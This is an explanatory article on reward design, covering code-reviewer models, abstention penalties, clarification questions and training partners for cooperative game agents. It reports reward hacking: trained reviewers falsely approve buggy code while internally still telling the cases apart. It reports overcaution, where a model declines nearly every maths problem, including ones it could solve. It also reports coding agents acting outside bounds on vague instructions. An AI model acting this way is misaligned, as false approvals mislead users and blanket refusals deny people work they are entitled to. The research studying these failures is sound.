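The code reviewer is a language model that reads a short program and answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program on that input to see whether it fails. Tests cannot confirm "correct" in this way, because passing them does not prove that a program is right. The reward is therefore b for every "correct", r for every counterexample that the checker accepts, and zero for every one that it rejects.

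On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is false but always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff. An honest report of a bug earns r with probability p, the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts, so it earns pr on average. Honest reports pay better than bluffs when

pr/b > 1.

One of their models started with p = 0.735. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, an honest report earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 0.5, a ratio of 1.47. With b = 0.8, the ratio drops to 0.92, so a bluff earns more. A developer could easily choose 0.8 without noticing the problem, because a confirmed bug would still earn more than an approval.

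The training method, GRPO, turns this difference into behaviour. It samples eight answers to the same question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. In a group with four honest reports and four bluffs, the average at b = 0.5 is about 0.62. Honest reports score 0.12 above it and become more common. At b = 0.8 the average is about 0.77, and the bluffs score 0.03 above it, a small advantage that recurs at every step.

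The rule is only approximate, because the training data also contains correct programs. Rewarding the model for calling these correct makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct too. This effect is strong at first and fades as the model's answers on the correct programs settle. For the two code models, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that honest reports would rise from the start only at ratios above about 2.1, and that at ratios between 1 and 2.1 they would fall first and recover later.

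### Results on both sides of the threshold

The researchers fixed b at 0.3, varied r, and tested each model on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs. The table gives the results at the end of training, usually after 100 steps.

| Ratio pr/b | 3B coder: buggy programs called buggy | 3B coder: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs called buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs called correct |
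|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Below the threshold, both models ended up approving almost everything. At 1.25, the coder's honest reports fell to zero before climbing back to 39%. In Phi's run at 1.6, the closest to the worked example of 1.47, honest reports fell from 65% to 24% by step 20 and recovered to 58% by step 100. A developer who stopped early would have judged the reward a failure.

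At a ratio of 3, the models caught most bugs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. The large reward for finding bugs makes "buggy" a more likely answer on every program, even correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements taken before training that this effect would outweigh the opposing effect of the correct programs at a ratio of about 2.2. When they trained the coder on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of 1.25, it called none of the correct programs correct by step 30. On code, then, almost no ratio increases honest reports from the start without also increasing false accusations.

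### Checked pay and random pay

The researchers used a logic task to separate the effect of the check from that of the average reward. The model had to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. "Derivable" earned b even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earned r only if the model listed everything that does follow. In a control condition, "underivable" earned r at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward for that answer was the same in both conditions at the start.

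At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four runs with random rewards, it ended at 1% or less. The checker rewards only valid answers, so the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Random rewards go to valid and invalid answers alike, so they don't train the model to produce more valid ones. Even with the checker, recovery was possible only from just below the threshold, and every run on this model at 0.80 or less collapsed.

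This suggests starting training with a generous reward and reducing it once the success rate has risen. On a harder version of the task, three runs that were first rewarded only for valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level that had put the original model at 0.92. Runs that started at that level fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended at 47% or less.

The collapsed models kept the ability to distinguish the cases. A simple classifier, fitted to their internal activations before training, still ranked a derivable case above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. Only their answers had changed, which are normally all that a user sees.

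### What a user of the reviewer can rely on

Suppose a team submits 1,000 programs, of which 100 have bugs, and the coder's rates from the table hold. Trained at a ratio of 0.95, the coder approves all 1,000, so the team learns nothing from its approval. At 2.0 it approves about 737, of which 26 have bugs, and flags 189 good programs. At 3.0 it approves 412, of which only 7 have bugs, but it flags 495 good programs. People who receive that many false reports may start to ignore the true ones.

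Users therefore need both error rates, because a useless reviewer can do very well on either one alone. They can also catch many false reports by running each counterexample and judging whether the output is wrong. They have no equivalent check for approvals, so a reviewer that starts approving nearly everything is suspect, even if the code seems to have improved.

The numbers may not hold for commercial reviewers. The models had at most 3.8 billion learned weights and trained for no more than 200 steps, with a single run for each code setting. The buggy programs were short exercises with one artificial change. The checker compared each with a correct version, which nobody has for newly written code. For both code models, the results show only that the threshold is between 0.95 and 2.0.

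### Paying for "I don't know"

The same arithmetic applies when a developer wants a machine to admit ignorance. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward a for "I don't know". The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, or 70% if a is 0.4.

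Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics problems with the first of these rewards. It was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, it declined to answer at most 3% of the test problems. At four times the break-even penalty, the model should still answer when it is at least 90% certain, but it declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one that it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

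GRPO makes such a collapse hard to undo. Once all eight sampled answers are "I don't know", they all score 0, so none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. A slightly excessive penalty, 1.25 times the break-even value, did less harm. The model still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose during training past the 75% that this penalty requires.

Including the penalty for an error in the training reward sometimes works better than applying it afterwards. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained separately for each penalty did better than an external cut-off when penalties were high. A single model given the penalty as an input responded to it only weakly, so including penalties in the reward may require a new training run for each one.

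*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes an alternative in which training doesn't set how heavily each kind of error counts. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.79 on average if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 if it reports 1. The developer then sets the confidence below which the system withholds an answer, much as the hospital sets its cut-off of 0.01.

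## Rewarding an assistant for finding out what the user wants

An assistant's user often leaves part of their goal unstated, whereas a hospital can state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed pneumonia. For example, a user who types "book a table for Friday" may care about the time, price and distance but mention none of them. The assistant can guess or ask, and its training reward strongly influences which it does.

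### Why a reward for the next reply favours a guess

Suppose an assistant orders one item for a user. The right item earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, and a question costs 0.2 because it takes up the user's time. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, ordering at once earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If the user's answer always reveals what they want, asking first earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Ordering at once earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the assistant's confidence. At 70% confidence that is only 0.4, so the assistant should ask. Ordering at once is better only when confidence is above 90%.

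The break-even confidence rises with the penalty for a mistake, as in Bansal and colleagues' model of accepting advice. If a wrong order earned −10, it would be about 98%. With the original penalty, if the answer led to the right item only 90% of the time, asking would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the break-even confidence would fall to 80%.

Now suppose training scores each reply separately. The question scores −0.2, because the correct order comes one turn later and counts towards a different reply. A guess still scores 2p − 1, so guessing scores higher than asking whenever the assistant's confidence is above 40%.

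*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training methods have this flaw, including those that turn people's ratings of single replies into a reward. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other first asks about the user's preferences. An automated judge of helpfulness rated the first reply higher. A score based only on the task gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result.

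### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation a formal model, which later work calls an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set of world states s, with a set of actions for each player and a rule for how their actions change the state;
- a hidden parameter θ, which describes what the person wants, and a set Θ of its possible values;
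- a single reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which counts for both players, where a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's;
- a prior, the starting probabilities of the states and of the values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

Only the person observes θ. The two players' policies, π_H and π_R, share one score, the joint expected return:

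J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The sum runs over the time steps t, and E is the average over the possible goals and the ways the game can unfold.

The machine keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. After each action by the person, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × probability that a person with goal θ would act this way

The last factor is a model of the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, so the machine does not need the rest of the history. In the shopping example, θ is the item the user wants, and a question is an action that lowers the reward by 0.2 and prompts an informative reply.

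The reward has no term for asking or teaching. Both emerge because the players share the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the machine initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the machine assumes this work is efficient, it learns only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine infers an even preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on the demonstration and gains 3.2 afterwards. Efficient work is therefore not always the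 best demonstration, which matters for developers who train machines on recordings of experts.

Exact solutions require planning over every belief the machine might come to hold, which quickly takes too much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Larger games still need approximations, such as the one in the AssistanceZero experiment.

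### When the prior or the model of the user is wrong

Whether the assistant asks at the right times depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it is 95% confident in its guesses but right only 70% of the time. It orders without asking and earns an average reward of 0.4, when asking would have earned 0.8. If it is instead 70% confident but right 95% of the time, it asks every time and earns 0.8, when ordering at once would have earned 0.9. In this example, acting too soon loses four times as much reward as asking too often. An assistant can also misjudge how much a question bothers the user. If it assumes a penalty of 0.02 when the true penalty is 0.2, it keeps asking until it is 99% confident.

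In some cases the person cannot correct the machine. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot building a shape from blocks, with two blocks already stacked. Each adds one more, the person first. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Their naive robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants both blocks at the side must start there, while someone who wants the L starts there half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the side-by-side goal is b, a block at the side raises it to

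b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still considers the L more likely. It puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the L and completes it. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants both blocks at the side cannot prevent the L.

Lazarski and Fisac address this with a robot that expects the person to anticipate how the naive robot will interpret each move. A person who wants the L and reasons this way starts on top, because that move makes the naive robot certain of the goal. The new robot therefore takes a block at the side as a signal of the other goal and becomes certain after that one move, whatever its prior. They prove that this solution is optimal for the whole game if each goal has its own signal and sending the signal doesn't reduce the reward. The robot's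 certainty also depends on the person always picking the best move.

Earlier alignment research questioned such robots because they depend on people intending to teach. In the block game, for example, a person who wants the L but doesn't think about signals may well start at the side. The new robot then adds a second block there, although the naive robot with b = 0.25 would have completed the L. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. That benefits people who know or can discover what each move signals. The paper's evidence is mathematical, and no people played the game.

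A more basic problem arises when the set of goals Θ omits the true one, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose an assistant considers only a blue mug and a red one, and the user wants green. When the user rejects red, the assistant becomes certain of blue and orders it. As a partial safeguard, the assistant can hold off acting when the user's behaviour is unlikely under every goal in Θ. It can also ask an open question, such as "which colour?", which a language model can do without a list of goals. Neither helps if the user hasn't yet decided what they want, because the formal model assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ never changes.

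### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

CollabLLM trains a language model on an estimate of each reply's long-run effect. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply, g the user's goal and f the turns that follow, the reward for the reply is

E over possible f [ score of the whole conversation h, m, f, given g ].

To estimate this average, Wu and colleagues have another language model play the user. It knows the goal and continues the conversation for a set number of turns. The score of each continuation adds up three terms:

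task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement score

Tokens are the word fragments that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each. Another model acts as judge and scores engagement from 0 to 1. A question can now earn a high reward by leading to a better result. A needless question lengthens the conversation without improving the result, so it earns a lower reward unless the judge finds it engaging.

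Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. The assistant had to help write a document resembling one of 100 published articles, solve 600 programming problems, or answer 200 hard mathematics questions. They compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows the training variant with the largest overall gains.

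| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | Trained on long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the article (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: average pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, and the trained model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems. The reported 46.3% gain in interactivity is weaker evidence, because the training reward already included a judge's score for engagement. Rewards that covered only the immediate reply produced worse results on the document task, even when they included the same three terms. This supports the argument that looking ahead matters.

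In a user study, 201 paid online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied. They also spent 10.4% less time than people with the original model and 15.6% less than people with the prompted one. Each participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how much time users would save if they could stop early. Participants also rated their own documents.

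Participants' comments help explain the difference between the two assistants that asked questions. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Another reported that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given, so training had not eliminated repeated questions.

In a separate test on questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common ambiguous requests are and how much needless questions annoy the user.

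### Rewarding the question itself

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model directly for asking good questions. The model receives up to 1 for correctly putting its private reasoning and its question in separate tags, and a further reward when a judge model rates the question as relevant, clear, specific and useful for the task. Training gives no reward for completing the task.

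They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on artificial conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains, each containing an ambiguity that called for a question. With a simulated user, the share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Good early questions apparently prevented longer misunderstandings.

Training on the contrast between asking and not asking may matter more than using reinforcement learning. A version trained on pairs of conversations, one where the assistant succeeded by asking a question and one where it failed without asking, completed 45.7% of tasks. The difference between this and the reinforcement learning version is well within the reported variation. A version trained only to imitate the successful conversations completed 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged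 the questions and played the user, so the gains may partly reflect questions that suit that model.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions. In the shopping example, a bonus of 0.3 per question would exceed the 0.2 deducted for asking. Asking would then earn 1.1 and ordering without asking at most 1, so the assistant would ask even when it was certain what the user wanted. The training conversations may have limited this problem, since they rarely gave the model a reason not to ask. A reward based on the result, as in CollabLLM, needs no bonus, but it requires a simulated user whose later turns are realistic.

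### The cost of attention

A fixed price of 0.2 treats all questions as equally burdensome. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead charge 1 to 3 units for each one:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Both added penalties run from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the user has already answered the question or the assistant could look the answer up. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring than the other, it was the one with the higher penalty 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgements barely better than chance.

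The researchers then tested eight language models in customer service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. With no limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per session on average. The table shows the effect of a limit.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
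| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total reward understates the effect of strict limits on questions, because the models earned much of it without asking anything. A limit of one question loses half of the reward that questions add. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit of three suits people who would give up more than about two points of reward, on a scale of 100, to avoid one unit of cost.

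The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor guide to their value. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as questions increase, because irrelevant answers clutter the model's context. The benefit of asking also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises task completion by about 15 points when the goal is unclear, but by only about 1 point when the user has left out a constraint. In that case, the main benefit is that the agent keeps to the constraints slightly more often.

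All these figures for questions and rewards depend on simulated users, whose behaviour can reverse a result. With a limit of one question, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each proposed question against a record of earlier answers. This raised the model's reward by 11.7 points when the simulated users disclosed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. The researchers don't know which behaviour is closer to that of real customers. CollabLLM's study with real people is therefore especially important evidence, although it covers only one kind of task.

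### How often deployed agents ask

Records of real work suggest that coding agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts.

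Anthropic's own study found higher rates. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. A blog post by the software vendor Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap between the studies, but Baumann and colleagues found their lower rate surprising.

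An agent that asks few questions may be behaving well, since many requests are clear, or it may be guessing when it should ask. Logs alone rarely show what the user had in mind, but controlled tests can separate the two cases. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when the answer is valuable, reports that methods with similar rates of asking differ substantially in how well they recognise when a question is needed.

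*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. Each instruction had 32 versions, some precise and some vague, and the agents could act without approval. Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software that ran it. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it gave only a vague description that fitted several targets, 9% of such runs were correct and stayed within bounds.

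By the arithmetic of the shopping example, an agent should be more confident before acting without asking when a mistake would do more harm. But these agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Most of the models were small, and newer agents may do better.

Besides the training reward, the software a model runs in affects how often it asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs within OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% within OpenCode, an alternative program for running coding agents. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it.

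## Choosing the partners a machine practises with

Some of the assistants in the previous section learned from simulated users, whose behaviour affected what the assistants learned. Practice partners also affect what machines learn about physical tasks they share with people. In reinforcement learning, a practice partner's moves determine which situations the machine encounters and which of its actions earn a reward, so practice partners are a form of training data. In the herding game, changing only the practice partner made a machine's paths slightly more like people's.

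### Why practice partners matter more in cooperation

Self-play has produced machines that beat human experts at Go without practising with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In each game, the machine chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

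An opponent's mistakes can't hurt a machine that plans for perfect play, but a partner's mistakes do. In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the machine's score low. A machine that plans for a perfect opponent goes right, where the worst it can get is 3. If the person then makes a mistake, the machine gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players want the same high score. A machine that plans for a perfect partner goes left, where the best joint result is 8. If the person then makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

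Coordination can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners share it. For example, two cooks in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Suppose they deliver ten soups if they walk the same way, two if they walk opposite ways, and nine if one cook waits to see which way the other goes.

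A machine that practises with copies of itself can learn to walk clockwise every time, which earns ten soups. If half of all people walk anticlockwise, the machine averages only six soups with people. If half of its practice partners had walked anticlockwise too, training would have favoured waiting to see which way the partner walks, because that would have earned nine soups instead of six.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the machine has never met. They tested it with *cross-play*, which pairs machines from separate training runs. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents averaged 287 points with copies of themselves but only 41 with agents from other runs of the same training.

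### The 2019 cooking experiment

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that has since become the standard test in this field. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them.

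The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a shorter route to different things. In Forced Coordination neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it, but this option is easy to overlook.

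The researchers recorded pairs of online workers playing together. After they discarded games that were too short or very poor, 12 to 17 recordings remained for each kitchen, usually about 16. They split these randomly into two halves and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as a practice partner, and the other took the place of a person during tests. Each model was a small neural network that predicted a player's next action from 64 features, such as the position of the nearest onion.

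These human models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in one place. In three kitchens, most of the models played about as well with a copy of themselves as average people did together, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The study compared three agents built without human data and three built with it:

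- a self-play agent;
- an agent from population-based training, in which a group of agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst;
- a planner that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, makes one move and then plans again;
- an agent that learned by reinforcement learning with the imitation model as its partner, after starting in self-play;
- a planner that uses the imitation model to predict its partner's moves;
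- the imitation model itself, acting as the machine teammate.

The self-play and population agents were excellent with copies of themselves, but struggled to match even the imitation model when paired with the simulated person. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better, coming closer to the score of a reference agent that had practised with the simulated person.

Planning was feasible in only two kitchens, and there its results depended more on an accurate human model. The planner did well with an exact model of the simulated person, but with the other imitation model it got stuck in loops and could do worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner.

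Sixty online workers then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one by population-based training, and one with a human model. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, and in some cases it did better with a person than two people did together.

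The advantage was still smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for instance, those agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if a person stood in the way, and people learned to move aside, which the simulated person could not learn to do. A team can therefore score well even when the machine is poorly matched to its partner, because the person may be adapting to the machine. The advantage was also weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitation model was a poor model of people.

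Practice with a human model changed which pots the agents used in Asymmetric Advantages. The self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait there for the person to deliver a soup while he or she was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a human model used both pots.

The imitation model may have helped because it resembled people, or because it was erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because population-based training should then have made agents more robust too, and it did not. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

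### Partners saved at several skill levels

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested that possibility. They argue that population-based training fails in cooperative games because agents that train together learn to play alike. Their alternative, *fictitious co-play*, trains 32 self-play agents separately so that each can develop its own conventions. It saves a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and after training, which gives 96 partners of varying skill.

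A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners' weights stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The saved copies add variety without extra training, because they come from stages each agent passes through anyway.

The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of partner that the agents had not met in training.

| Test partner | Pool with all three skill levels | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied network designs |
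|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners from training cut deliveries by more than half when the machine worked with a model imitating a person. Varying the partners' network designs recovered only part of the loss.

In a study with 114 people, teams scored higher with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents from self-play, population-based training or practice with a human model, and people strongly preferred it. Variety among practice partners therefore mattered more in this study than resemblance to a person. However, the comparison put the agent trained with a human model at a disadvantage. It practised with a single imitation model that had learned from half of five recordings per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues' model had learned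 from half of about 16.

The method is still used in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), which builds its pool of 16 partners partly from agents saved during training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead gets variety by training partners to follow incompatible conventions. In its user study, only this method produced an agent that beat 3.25, the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

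### Partners with preferences of their own

All the partners in a fictitious co-play pool learned from the same reward, so none of them has a reason to play in ways that the reward makes inefficient, though people often play that way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the paper's fictitious co-play pool made only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool added onions and ruined it.

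Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each practice partner a private reward that scores events in the game:

private reward = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

The weights w in each partner's private reward are random. If a partner earns 2 for each tomato in the pot and nothing for an onion, it learns to fetch tomatoes despite the long walk. Each such partner trains alongside an agent that pursues the ordinary game score. The researchers discard partners whose event counts are too similar. The remaining partners make up half of a pool of 36, and agents with no private reward make up the other half. The final machine practises with this pool and learns from the game score alone.

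The resulting agent scored 278 in the distant-tomato kitchen when its partner was a scripted one that always put tomatoes in the pot, while agents trained with three other methods scored between 16 and 23. The gap was much smaller with most other scripted partners. The method did about as well as the best alternative, or slightly better, when the partners were learned models of people in the older onion-only kitchens.

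Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. During free play, the volunteers ranked the new agent as clearly more helpful than the others. When told to score as highly as possible, they did about equally well with all the agents in two simple kitchens, but better with the new agent in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, teams scored 383 with the new agent and 317 to 324 with the others. In the distant-tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a half-filled pot, and people who preferred onions lost almost nothing by playing with it.

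The method requires someone to list the events that people might care about. That is easy in a game with three objects but harder at a packing bench, where one person may group fragile items and another may clear the nearest shelf first. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a private reward that can reproduce it. But a random search over a short list of events will not find every such reward, and real people change how they play.

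Kang and colleagues do without the list by penalising partners for coming close to particular game states. A partner might then learn to take a detour round one corner of the kitchen. Their scheme gradually stops penalising states the task depends on, such as picking up a dish, because a partner that avoided them would be useless. In a study with 40 people, their agent scored highest in all five original kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. The researchers tuned the method's settings for each environment, and its performance depends noticeably on them.

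### Partners drawn from a generative model

Even a pool of 36 or 96 partners leaves gaps between their playing styles. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fill these gaps with a model that can generate unlimited new partners. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, which represents the player's style. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Drawing a random z before each practice game gives the machine a new partner, whose style may lie between those of recorded players.

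The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. In their best version, Liang and colleagues train the model on many simulated games and then adjust it with 20 to 50 human ones. They then find the average z of the human recordings and draw practice partners from around that point. The machine spends less time on styles that no person would use, and the simulated games make up for the small number of human recordings.

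Eighty people tested the agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version where each soup can be onion or tomato. The version that used human recordings scored 60% above the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43% above it in the harder kitchen. Even without human data, agents that practised with the generative model scored 88 in the harder kitchen, compared with 64 for agents that practised directly with the same simulated pool.

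This study also complicates the earlier case against human data. In the harder kitchen, an agent that had practised with a simple imitation model beat every agent that had practised directly with a simulated pool, including the fictitious co-play agent. This is probably because a complex kitchen allows many strategies, and simulated agents miss some that people use. The study also had more human recordings than Strouse and colleagues, who had only five per kitchen, and this may also have helped.

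A generative model can only recombine what its data contains, a limit Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". The pool of partners built from incompatible conventions never learned to use tomatoes, because mixing onion and tomato strategies could ruin a game beyond repair. A generative model trained on that pool left tomatoes out too, and the agent trained with that model did poorly with people.

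### Partners chosen to expose weaknesses

Choosing partners at random wastes practice on those the machine already handles well. A second program, called an *adversary*, can pick difficult partners to concentrate training on the machine's weaknesses. But if the adversary is rewarded simply for low team scores, it learns to pick partners that sabotage the task.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, reward it instead for finding partners with high *regret*:

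regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the machine

Suppose one partner stands in a corner all game. It scores 0 with a copy of itself and 60 with the machine, which does all the cooking, so its regret is 0 − 60 = −60. A second partner passes onions over the counter. It scores 200 with a copy of itself and 80 with the machine, so its regret is 200 − 80 = 120. An adversary that looks for low scores picks the first partner. An adversary that looks for high regret picks the second, and the machine has more to learn from that one.

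Choosing partners that produce high regret can still select saboteurs. A partner could learn a secret signal, cooperate with copies of itself that give the signal and obstruct everyone else, which would produce very high regret. Chaudhary and colleagues prevent this by letting the adversary choose only the partner's style, z, in a generative model whose learned weights are fixed. Because the model learned from cooperative games, it should produce only cooperative partners. When the researchers had the adversary seek low scores instead of high regret, it kept returning to a few unproductive styles, including a partner that stood still in a corner, and the machine trained with these partners did worse.

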